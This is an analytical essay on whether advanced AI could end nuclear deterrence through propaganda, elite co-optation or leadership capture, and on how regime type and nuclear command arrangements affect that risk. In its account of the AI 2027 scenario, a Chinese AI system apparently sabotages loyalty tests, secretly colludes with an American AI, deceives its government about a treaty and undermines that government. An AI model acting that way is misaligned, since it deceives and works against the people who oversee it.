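# How democratic and autocratic nuclear states compare in vulnerability to AI-enabled political warfare

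## Nuclear deterrence, political warfare and types of regime

Nuclear deterrence is the use of nuclear weapons to dissuade other states from attacking, or from making demands so extreme that a government would rather risk nuclear war than accept them. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly admit to having any. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that these states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned around 83 per cent of those.

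Political warfare is the attempt to change another state's politics or policy by means short of war, such as propaganda, money and spies. Analysts usually treat it separately from nuclear deterrence, which they discuss in terms of missiles and submarines. But some writers on advanced AI suggest that a state far ahead in AI might end a rival's deterrent without touching its warheads, by changing who governs the rival or what its rulers want. Whether a democracy or a dictatorship would resist that better depends on what a deterrent consists of and on who holds power in each kind of state.

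### What a deterrent consists of

A state is deterred when it expects its objective to be too hard or too uncertain to achieve, or expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this standard account in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A nuclear penalty requires weapons that survive the attack, so second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, matters more than the number of warheads. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably gained nothing.

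Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack and a potential attacker who believes that someone would order their use. That order would come after deterrence had failed, when retaliation could no longer save the people it was supposed to protect. Winter-Levy calls this the "balance of nerves". The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington cannot push Moscow very far on anything the Russians care about enough, because Moscow can always raise the risk of escalation.

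A rough formula shows how the two halves combine. Let B be what an attacker stands to gain and C the damage that retaliation would do to it. Let s be the attacker's estimate of the chance that enough of the victim's weapons would survive and get through, and w its estimate of the chance that the victim's leaders would then fire them. The attack looks like a bad bet when

s × w × C > B

Because s and w multiply, there is no threat if either is zero. But deterrence can hold even when w is very small. If, purely for illustration, C is a thousand times B and s is 90 per cent, w needs only to exceed about 0.11 per cent. Real leaders do not make this calculation, but it seems right that a hesitant leadership threatening to destroy cities deters nearly as well as a resolute one. A rival trying to end deterrence by weakening will would therefore have to remove almost all of it.

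A state's willingness to use nuclear weapons also varies with the stakes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake there to risk a Russian counterstrike. A threat to retaliate against an invasion of the United States itself is far easier to believe. A nuclear state can therefore decline to fight over a distant sea and still have its deterrent. It loses that deterrent when a rival can demand, without fearing retaliation, things a government would normally risk everything for, such as its territory or its own survival.

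Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy every weapon in one blow, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that are launched. All three lower s, but none works by changing the mind of the person who decides whether to retaliate, or by replacing that person. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened state might build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically. This would not entirely remove the vulnerability to political warfare, because a government would still have to build the system and leave it switched on.

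### Three ways of ending a deterrent

*Dismantling* is the plainest outcome. In a democracy, a party might win office on a promise to disarm, then scrap the submarines and take the warheads apart over two terms. Foreign governments could watch and perhaps inspect the results, and a later government that regretted the decision would need years to rebuild.

With *unwillingness to use*, the weapons still work, but the leadership will not fire them under any circumstances and the rival knows it. For example, a president might conclude that killing millions of people in revenge is never justified, and appoint ministers and commanders who agree. A neighbour that learns of this could then annex a border province. If the neighbour still suspected that the president might fire, the deterrent would keep working as a bluff. This outcome can reverse suddenly if the president dies and the successor is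 willing to fire.

Under *subordination*, a state keeps its arsenal and remains ready to use it, but a rival directs the state. For example, a ruler who kept his throne only because a foreign power warned him of a plot might now clear every large decision with that power. His missiles would still deter third countries but would no longer restrain his patron. Satellite images of his launchers would not show the change.

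One outcome can lead to another. For example, a ruler under foreign direction might later agree to disarm. But the three outcomes leave very different evidence, so a government watching only for the first would miss the other two.

### Political warfare and its targets

The best-known definition of political warfare comes from George Kennan, who directed policy planning at the US State Department early in the Cold War. In *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum*, Kennan (1948) defined it as the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war," to achieve national objectives. Overt political warfare included alliances, economic measures such as the Marshall Plan, and "white" propaganda, whose sponsor is openly identified. Covert political warfare included secret support for friendly groups abroad, "black" psychological warfare, and encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states.

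He wanted a public committee of private Americans, with covert government guidance, to supply refugee leaders from the Soviet bloc with printing presses and microphones. He also wanted to give secret help to anti-communists in threatened countries, which he thought urgent because communists were reportedly planning to disrupt the Marshall Plan through labour unrest in France. His proposal to sabotage Near Eastern oil installations if the Soviets were about to capture them was close to the limit of what "short of war" could mean.

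Taken literally, Kennan's definition of political warfare covers most of foreign policy, including trade agreements. A narrower definition, limited to efforts to change another state's politics or policy, is more useful for the question of deterrence. Kennan also thought Americans handicapped themselves by believing in a basic difference between peace and war. Nuclear deterrence depends on that difference because it threatens a response to an attack. A campaign of persuasion or bribery may never include an event that anyone would recognise as an attack.

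The methods differ mainly in whom they target. An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort, often with a hidden sponsor, to change what a population or group believes or does. For example, a foreign intelligence service might secretly pay a newspaper to turn its readers against a new missile. *Elite co-optation* means winning over people who hold power below the leader, such as the general who commands the missile force, through money, favours, threats or shared interest. *Leadership capture* means gaining lasting control over the leader's own decisions, or putting a compliant leader in office. The categories sometimes overlap. A foreign state that interferes in an election, for instance, may be using an influence operation on voters to install a leader it can control.

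### Electoral democracies, personalist regimes and party regimes

How much each method can achieve depends on who matters in the target state. In an electoral democracy, voters matter because they can remove leaders in competitive elections, and parties matter because they choose the candidates. In an autocracy, it is harder to tell who matters because the formal constitution is often a façade.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) classifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 by who controlled policy, the selection of leaders and the security apparatus. Regimes controlled by a ruling party are called dominant-party regimes, or party regimes for short, and those where one man had discretion over policy and personnel are called personalist, whether or not he was a military officer. Such a man often keeps his position by balancing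 rival groups of supporters. The paper distinguishes strongmen from officers whose colleagues could restrain them by looking at facts such as who ran the security services and whether the dictator had killed or jailed other officers. It also has categories for monarchies, military regimes and a few rarer types, and allows for hybrids.

Another school of political science, associated with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, classifies regimes by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader must keep to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues agree that this group is central but argue that its size doesn't show whether its members can restrain the leader. A junta and a strongman might depend on equally few people under identical formal institutions, yet the junta's members could overrule their chief while the strongman's supporters could not. An outsider waging political warfare can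 use the coalition's size to estimate how many people it must win over, but it also needs to know whether those people have enough power over the leader to change anything.

In personalist dictatorships, the leader is about as likely to fall in a given year as the whole regime, whereas party regimes lose leaders more often than they collapse because the party finds a replacement. This suggests that capturing or removing the leader would change more in a personalist state, although these figures describe coups, uprisings and elections and don't test the effects of foreign manipulation. After losing power, 69 per cent of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in party regimes, which gives personalist leaders a strong reason to hold on to anything that protects their rule.

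The fall of an autocrat does not usually produce a democracy. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democratisation. Judging by this record, a rival that toppled a dictator would be unlikely to get a friendly elected government in his place.

The types are simplifications, as Joseph Wright, the classification's second author, has said. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (2014) describes his alternative, which uses scales built from 25 variables to measure how party-based a country is and how that changes over time, with Communist China as his example.

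### Where the nine nuclear-armed states stand

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives countries' current ratings, using Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) data, which draw on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with checks on the executive and the rule of law. A separate scheme sorts countries into four classes. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive, and electoral autocracies hold them without enough freedom or fairness. Electoral democracies hold elections that are free and fair enough, and in liberal democracies courts and legislatures also constrain the executive. Both kinds of democracy are electoral democracies in the ordinary sense that their leaders can lose an election.

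The first three columns of figures and labels below come from V-Dem and describe the end of 2025. The last column is a judgement that follows the approach of Geddes and colleagues, whose data stop in 2010.

| State | V-Dem class | Index score | Rank of 179 | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy | 0.80 | 9 | Electoral democracy |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 30 | Electoral democracy |
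| Israel | Electoral democracy | 0.59 | 48 | Electoral democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 51 | Electoral democracy |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 105 | Disputed |
| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | 0.18 | 117 | Indirect military rule |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 162 | Personalist |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 171 | Party, with growing personal rule |
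| North Korea | Closed autocracy | 0.01 | 178 | Personalist, with a ruling party |

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators warn, in a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues, that the breakpoints between classes are arbitrary and that countries with the same label may be quite dissimilar. Russia, for example, has the same label as India because it holds multiparty presidential elections, but its score is 0.02 from China's and 0.20 from India's. The personalist category describes Russia better, since nobody expects Vladimir Putin to lose one of those elections.

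India is harder to classify. V-Dem rates it as an autocracy, not a borderline case, and its score has fallen substantially over ten years. Yet Indian voters removed a national government in 2014 and ended the ruling party's majority in 2024, so India passes the test of whether leaders can lose elections. It probably belongs with the democracies when assessing vulnerability to a campaign aimed at voters, but its low score is a better guide to whether a free press or an independent opposition could expose such a campaign.

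Pakistan fits none of the three main types. The closest category in Geddes and colleagues is indirect military rule, in which competitive elections choose the formal leaders while the military keeps popular parties out or controls key areas of policy. A rival that won over a Pakistani prime minister might therefore gain little influence over nuclear decisions, depending on how command of the weapons is arranged.

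China and North Korea are clearly closed autocracies, though each mixes party and personal rule. China removed its presidential term limits in 2018, and North Korea has a ruling party but has been led by one family for three generations.

The United States' democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, a drop that V-Dem puts at about three times the next largest in any country. Most of the decline was in media freedom and Congress's oversight of the president. The measures of election quality did not change, partly because experts reassess them only in election years. American voters can still replace their leaders, but V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025. If a foreign power gained a hold over a president, Congress would be in a weaker position to obstruct him than it was a year earlier.

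## The claim that advanced AI could end a nuclear deterrent through politics

Most writing about AI and nuclear deterrence concerns hardware. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), for example, Govind Pimpale of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. These systems would lower s in the formula s × w × C > B, where s is the expected chance that enough weapons survive and get through.

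The political claim is that AI could instead reduce w, the expected chance that the leaders would fire, to nearly zero. Fewer people make this claim, and they tend to make it briefly, in pieces about other subjects.

### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a Substack essay, discusses this claim at greater length than most sources. The essay is about whether the United States could overcome a rival's arsenal if it had superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three routes it considers are a disarming first strike, a defence against retaliation, and "escalation management". The last means persuading the rival's leaders not to retaliate, or taking so little from them at a time that no single loss seems worth a nuclear war.

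In the paper's Taiwan example, Washington gradually builds overwhelming conventional forces, while sophisticated propaganda encourages the Chinese elite to believe that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable acts of automated sabotage hold back Chinese industry and military research, so the American lead keeps growing.

The essay acknowledges that nobody can predict which demand will make a leader escalate. His decision may depend on domestic politics or personal honour, and he might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation. The attacker's AI would therefore have to predict or manipulate that decision. The essay expects superhuman persuasion to work very well on an ordinary person without help. It tentatively expects a leader with his own AI advisers to be much safer, because he would trust them more than the attacker's AI and they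 would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

That last advantage seems doubtful in the essay's example. If the United States really had overwhelming forces around Taiwan, the propaganda would be accurate, and an honest Chinese AI would confirm it.

The essay ranks the possible targets mainly by their ability to build AI. The United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its leaders and improve its forces. Russia has far more warheads than China but, in the essay's estimate, almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless China helped, Russia's economy and army would become obsolete, and its political system might then collapse as the Soviet one did. The smaller nuclear powers are the easiest targets because they have fewer warheads and depend more on outsiders. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

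The ranking doesn't take regime type into account. It puts Britain, France and Israel in the bottom group with Pakistan and North Korea, and leaves out the United States, which is always the attacker. The Soviet comparison is also awkward, because a rival's political collapse doesn't necessarily end its deterrent. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and still deters the United States with it.

Scott Alexander makes the claim in one sentence of *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares the first state to get superintelligence with the United States in the late 1940s, when it alone had the bomb and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use it on the Soviets before they caught up. He says a state with superintelligence would have a similar incentive to act quickly but perhaps a gentler way to do it, since "maybe you can use it to cause a bloodless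 regime change", though he doesn't explain how.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes a little further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He imagines advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect other states from whoever owned this system, as some people expect. He mentions attacks on submarines and early-warning satellites, as well as "influence operations against the operators of nuclear weapons infrastructure". He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country without "a clear moment where it's obvious what is going on", so the victim would never see an occasion to retaliate.

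Takeover by propaganda is the more radical of these two suggestions. Influence on the operators would weaken a deterrent in an open confrontation, but a country that lost its independence to propaganda might never reach that point. Amodei immediately adds that maybe none of this is feasible, and he warns readers at the start not to take the essay's risks as certain or even likely. The attacker he fears most is the Chinese Communist Party. But he also wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", so he evidently thinks autocracies are vulnerable too.

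Other sources discuss the claim in even less detail. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong forum post, lists "superpersuasion" alongside autonomous and biological weapons as a possible source of a decisive advantage, and a commenter objected that the post didn't explain its big claims. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale notes that a leader known to be a pacifist makes his country less safe. He lists "social engineering" among the pathways that might alone let one actor dominate the rest, but he defers assessing it to a later instalment.

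### The coup in AI 2027

The most detailed account of a nuclear-armed government falling this way is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Alexander helped a team of forecasters write. It follows two invented rival companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI escapes human control and takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best model has goals of its own and spends a few months rebuilding it, while DeepCent suspects the same problem but adopts a quick fix for fear of falling behind.

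By February 2028 the new American model, Safer-3, could run mass influence campaigns better than the CIA if it had a state's resources, and they would be harder to trace. When the President asks it for advice, it offers three strategies: hold back and let China overtake the United States, make a deal, or race. Racing would eventually let the United States crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". Safer-3 warns that China, which is already making vague threats, might realise what was happening and go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The President decides to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight or that the two sides can reach a deal before a war turns nuclear.

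Both countries soon have superhuman systems. The Chinese one, DeepCent-2, works inside the military and advises the government, which has come to trust it. At a summit in June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it. The Chinese suspect a trick but agree to run some American-designed tests on their own computers. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged the tests.

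In July DeepCent-2, which is pursuing resources for its own research rather than China's interests, secretly approaches its American counterpart, Safer-4. The two systems divide outer space, with most going to the stronger American side, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let the United States install a puppet government in China in return for a few per cent more. They also write a decoy treaty that gives both publics the peace they want. Under it, both countries replace their chips with hardware that can run only a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 will enforce the secret deal as well as the peace. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, so the Chinese government believes that Consensus-1 will just enforce the peace.

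Two years later, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones, and elections are then held. Similar events occur elsewhere, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

In this scenario, the party falls because it has entrusted its security and diplomacy to an AI system that is secretly working against it. Very little depends on persuading the Chinese public. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* mentions foreign adversaries as one possible source of such hidden loyalties, though it rates the leaders of AI projects as the greater danger. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* counts China's AI industry as the country's best protection, but here that industry destroys the regime.

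The scenario is also a poor guide to whether a democracy would have done better. The American AI is loyal because the writers assume OpenBrain's repairs worked. Even so, a small committee that includes the President controls it, and the 2028 election is reasonably fair only because enough members vote to keep it fair. In an appendix, the writers consider that the committee might later use the AI to bring public opinion into line with its wishes.

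AI 2027 leaves out what happened to China's warheads during the coup. Perhaps the treaty had removed the fear of war, or the same AI systems blocked the launch orders. Either would need explaining, because a deterrent should have made a difference here. The writers call the scenario a forecast rather than a recommendation and admit that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about keeping AI loyal. They also say that AI progress in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

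### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step. Put together, their claims come to something like this:

1. AI gives one state a large advantage in persuasion and political planning.
2. The advantage works on the people who matter to a rival's deterrent.
3. The rival cannot match it with AI of its own.
4. It works before the rival reacts.
5. The rival's leaders do not respond with nuclear weapons, or with a nuclear threat that stops the campaign.

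If all five premises are true, the deterrent ends without an attack. If someone gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of about 17 per cent. It is easy to forget that assumption and set the later probabilities too low. For example, if premise 1 is true because one state is years ahead, premises 3 and 4 are much more likely than they look on their own.

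**Premise 1** concerns the attacker's AI, so the target's regime hardly matters. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill that some people have more of than others, with Bill Clinton at the far end of the bell curve for charm, as Usain Bolt is for running. How persuasive the best human is depends on how many humans there are, and it would be a strange coincidence if that person had also reached the limit of what is possible. A superintelligence might therefore be a step or two beyond Clinton. The AI 2027 team only "weakly" predicted this, and Alexander says that the scenario would not change much without it.

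The analogy suggests that AI could surpass the best humans, but not that the extra ability would matter much in politics. Unlike Bolt's speed, the success of a speech depends partly on other people, who may distrust anyone who wants something from them. Experiments so far have also provided more evidence about voters than about rulers. The part of the premise about planning may be easier to defend. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises on strategy, and an adviser who has worked out which general resents which minister may not need superhuman persuasiveness.

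Premise 2 depends on regime type more than the other premises do. In an electoral democracy, the people who matter include voters and party members, whom foreigners can reach fairly easily. In a personalist regime, they may be a few dozen men who distrust foreigners and one another. Amodei thinks a personal AI agent could reshape someone's opinions over months or years of daily contact. To use this method on another country, an attacker would presumably have to get its citizens to rely on the attacker's AI products or compromise the ones they already use. Banning foreign AI makes this harder. But the campaign in the Taiwan example targets the elite, and one that targets operators of nuclear weapons could in principle ignore the public.

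**Premise 3** depends mainly on who has good AI. Amodei argues that defending against propaganda will require comparably powerful AI, and he worries that whoever leads in AI could pull further ahead because each generation helps build the next. Pimpale thinks a slower takeoff is more likely, in which several projects improve at once and none gets a massive lead. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, likewise predicts that decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear weapons will be short-lived because rivals adapt.

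None of that separates democracies from autocracies, since the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, are one of each. Regime type could still affect how well a state uses the AI it has. An autocrat might need to protect only himself and his inner circle, while a democracy would somehow have to protect an electorate. But a ruler who relies on one central AI system has no independent source to check it against. In the scenario AI 2027, China's centralisation of its AI work improves security but creates a single point of failure.

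**Premise 4** would fail if the rival noticed its position in time and acted. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates how likely this is if the United States is on course to develop superintelligence alone. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, which explicitly includes the removal of the Communist Party, at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months, through attacks ranging from hacking to missile strikes, at about 60 per cent. Together these imply a chance of about 42 per cent that China would expect disempowerment and carry out such attacks. The state attempting political warfare also faces a trade-off, because the rival has time to notice if that state's AI improves slowly, but if it improves fast enough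 to surprise the rival, there is less time to run a political campaign before the surprise wears off.

Governments may have difficulty noticing a rival's superintelligence. American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test when their paper filters caught radioactive debris, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, nothing similar will reveal the first superintelligence. A leading state might also placate rivals that do notice. In one of the stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, other nuclear powers discover a secret superintelligence project, accept token concessions, and lose the months in which they could have stopped it. A government's institutions surely affect how fast it can respond, though the pace of AI development probably matters more.

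Whether **Premise 5** holds also depends on the regime. Losing an election is normal in a democracy. A prime minister who suspected that a foreign AI had swung the vote to a disarmament party could not sensibly respond with a nuclear threat, and would probably lack proof. A dictator has more reason to treat a threat to his rule as a nuclear matter, because personalist leaders who lose power often end up exiled, jailed or dead. He might well issue a nuclear threat if he recognised a foreign campaign to overthrow him. The premise therefore seems more likely to hold when the target is a democracy.

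But if C is a thousand times B, as in the earlier illustration, even a 0.2 per cent chance of provoking a devastating strike would make the campaign not worth attempting. Vague boundaries could also discourage a state from trying subversion, because it wouldn't know how the ruler would react. Delaney observes a similar effect on Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but behaves more cautiously than it would if it knew that nobody would shoot.

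### Does the record of failed coercion count against it?

The three ways of defeating a second strike that Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe are all physical. Delaney's reasons for thinking that even superintelligence would struggle against nuclear deterrence are physical too, such as command networks with no connection to the internet. But Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Lalwani and Winter-Levy in November 2025, also asked whether a state with superintelligence could coerce nuclear powers through economic, informational or cyber means, without threatening their arsenals.

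In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepted that new kinds of competition might "route around" nuclear weapons, but he doubted that this would get very far. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, yet they cannot make it do things it strongly opposes. He called the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". He expected the pattern to last as long as those states could credibly threaten an adversary's cities.

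This is a good reply to the gradual-concessions plan, which consists of demands, but it fits covert capture less well. Sanctions on North Korea can succeed only if Kim Jong Un decides that giving way is better than holding out. He knows who is putting pressure on him and what they want, and he can refuse. Someone trying to capture the North Korean leadership would try to avoid that decision by replacing Kim or changing what he wants. The condition about a credible threat is also in dispute, because a state whose leaders have become unwilling to fire can no longer make one, however many missiles it has.

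Pimpale distinguishes between public and covert capabilities. A state can reveal a public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, and get its way by threatening to use it. A covert capability works only while rivals don't know about it. Sanctions are public, but a plan to capture a government would normally have to stay covert. Historians are therefore likely to know about most attempts at coercion, successful or not, but a successful capture might look for years like an ordinary government making surprisingly friendly choices.

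Still, missing evidence is no reason to assume hidden successes, and the record has some relevance. The record Winter-Levy discusses includes information and cyber operations, which are often secret. The United States also had decades, and strong motives, to subvert the Soviet government. Kennan proposed a covert programme against the Soviet bloc in 1948, yet the Soviet regime lasted until 1991. Vietnam and the Taliban, which Winter-Levy also mentions, are relevant too, because in both cases the United States spent many years trying to shape another country's politics with far better technology than its opponents had, and lost.

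What these failures imply about AI depends on why they happened. If the Americans lacked skill and knowledge, for instance because they misread Vietnamese politics or had no sources close to the Soviet leadership, then a superhuman planner might do much better. If people are very hard to influence when they believe their survival or independence is at stake, more skill may not help much. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, since no state has yet had an advantage in persuasion as large as premise 1 assumes.

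Even an attacker that captured a government would later face something like the old problem of coercion. The attacker presumably wants something from the government it controls. If it wants a border province or the dismantling of the missile force, the ruler will have to give orders that generals and ministers will find hard to explain. Those officials may not have been won over, and some may be able to refuse the orders or remove the ruler.

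## Who controls each arsenal and who would have to be won over

A captured ruler needs more cooperation from officials to scrap his country's nuclear missiles than to leave them unused. If he has secretly decided never to fire, he only has to do nothing when a launch order is called for. To scrap the missiles, he needs commanders to hand them over, technicians to take them apart and, in some countries, legislators to change the law.

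### Who can order use

Only the American president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials join an emergency conference, describe the attack and explain the options. The president picks a plan, often from a book in the briefcase that an aide carries nearby, and proves his identity with codes on a card called the "biscuit". Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then carries out the order. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts think the president would have less than 10 of those minutes to decide.

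American officers have to obey an order only if it is legal, so a general could object that a strike was disproportionate. The Congressional Research Service thinks this would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. But these safeguards all apply to a president who wants to fire. If he doesn't, no general can give the order for him, so a rival that wants American missiles to stay in their silos during a short crisis has to win over only the president.

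Britain also leaves the decision to one person, the prime minister, but it plans for that person's death. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These letters of last resort stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The letters would be pointless if the crew needed a code from London to fire, so a British submarine must be able to fire without one. A prime minister could secretly order all four commanders not to retaliate, and the deterrent would still work unless a rival learned or guessed what the letters said.

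The French president also has sole authority. India's government announced in 2003 that only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, a committee chaired by the prime minister, can formally authorise a strike. It also mentioned alternate chains of command for retaliation, without describing them. Israel doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons and has published no rules for their use. Outsiders usually assume that the prime minister would decide with a few senior ministers.

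In Russia, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the General Staff turns his decision into launch orders. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases, but outside experts disagree about whether the president needs either man's cooperation to launch. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs it, but it is unclear whether he could order a launch against the wishes of the other members.

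The last column of this table is partly a judgement, because most of these states have no published procedure for giving up their weapons.

| State | Who can order use | Who could stop or delay the order | Who would have to agree to dismantle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody by right, though officers can question its legality | President and, for land-based missiles, both houses of Congress |
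| United Kingdom | Prime minister, or a submarine commander following the letter | Nobody with a known formal veto | Cabinet, with a majority in the House of Commons |
| France | President | Nobody with a known formal veto | President, though parliament votes the money |
| India | Political Council under the prime minister | Other council members | Cabinet, with a parliamentary majority |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority under the prime minister | The army chief, in practice | The army leadership, in practice |
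| Israel | Probably the prime minister and a few ministers | Unknown | Probably the same few people |
| Russia | President | Possibly the defence minister or General Staff | President, if the armed forces comply |
| China | Central Military Commission under Xi | Possibly other commission members | The party's top leaders |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, or commanders following his advance plan | Nobody known | Kim |

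By this count, regime type makes little difference to who can order nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France depend on one person as much as North Korea does. Regime type matters more for dismantling the force or replacing the leader.

### Pakistan's new chain of command

Pakistan shows why the person with formal authority over nuclear weapons may not be the one who would have to be won over. Under a 2010 law, the military's Strategic Plans Division and its parent headquarters ran all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). The National Command Authority above them included civilians, and an older membership list from the Stimson Center includes the finance and interior ministers alongside the service chiefs.

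A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also chief of defence forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that Munir now has full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The amendment also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, who oversees the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this officer for three years, but on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge an extension in court, according to The Express Tribune. The Express Tribune's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026) reports that the first commander took up the post in July 2026.

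Parliament passed matching changes to ordinary law in August. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that the opposition walked out of the lower house after members complained that they had not received copies of the bills. The Senate also passed the bills, according to News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026). Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* explains that the army chief, in his new role, and the nuclear commander both gain seats on the National Command Authority.

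On paper, the prime minister still chairs the authority and the federal government still controls the armed forces. A commentary in Asia Times, written before these votes, argued that the fundamentals had therefore not changed. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) makes the defence chief responsible to the federal government. But it also lets him retire or dismiss almost any officer, and parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove him, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. A simple majority of the lower house can remove the prime minister.

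A rival that captured the prime minister might therefore block a formal authorisation without being sure that the army would comply. Capturing the army chief would give it influence over the nuclear commander's appointment, any extension of his term and the careers of the officers around him.

### Retaliation that does not wait for the leader

Some states have arranged for retaliation to go ahead if the leader is dead or out of contact. North Korea's law of September 2022 reserves the decision for Kim, but it also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers his command, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The previous law, from 2013, gave the decision to the supreme commander of the army, while the new one gives it to the president of State Affairs and sets up a command organisation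 to assist him. Kim is the decision-maker under both, and APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects the organisation's role to be nominal.

Kim could make a strike automatic without a computer that fires by itself, by delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis. Analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* worry that this would raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation. Delegation also creates a domestic problem for a personalist ruler, because it gives officers a power he doesn't fully control. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes Kim as balancing the military value of the arsenal against the constraints of his highly personalised system.

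The defence website 19FortyFive reads the clause as a warning to Washington and Seoul that killing Kim, or cutting him off from his forces with a cyberattack, may not prevent retaliation. The clause offers much less protection against a foreign power quietly winning Kim over, because there would be no hostile attack to trigger the plan. Kim could also rewrite the plan, since it is his own.

If Kim noticed the campaign in time, he could threaten to use nuclear weapons in response. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the 2022 law's conditions for nuclear use, which include a catastrophic crisis threatening the existence of the state. That condition is broad enough to cover a foreign-backed uprising. Kim hardly needs the legal cover, but it makes his threat easier to believe.

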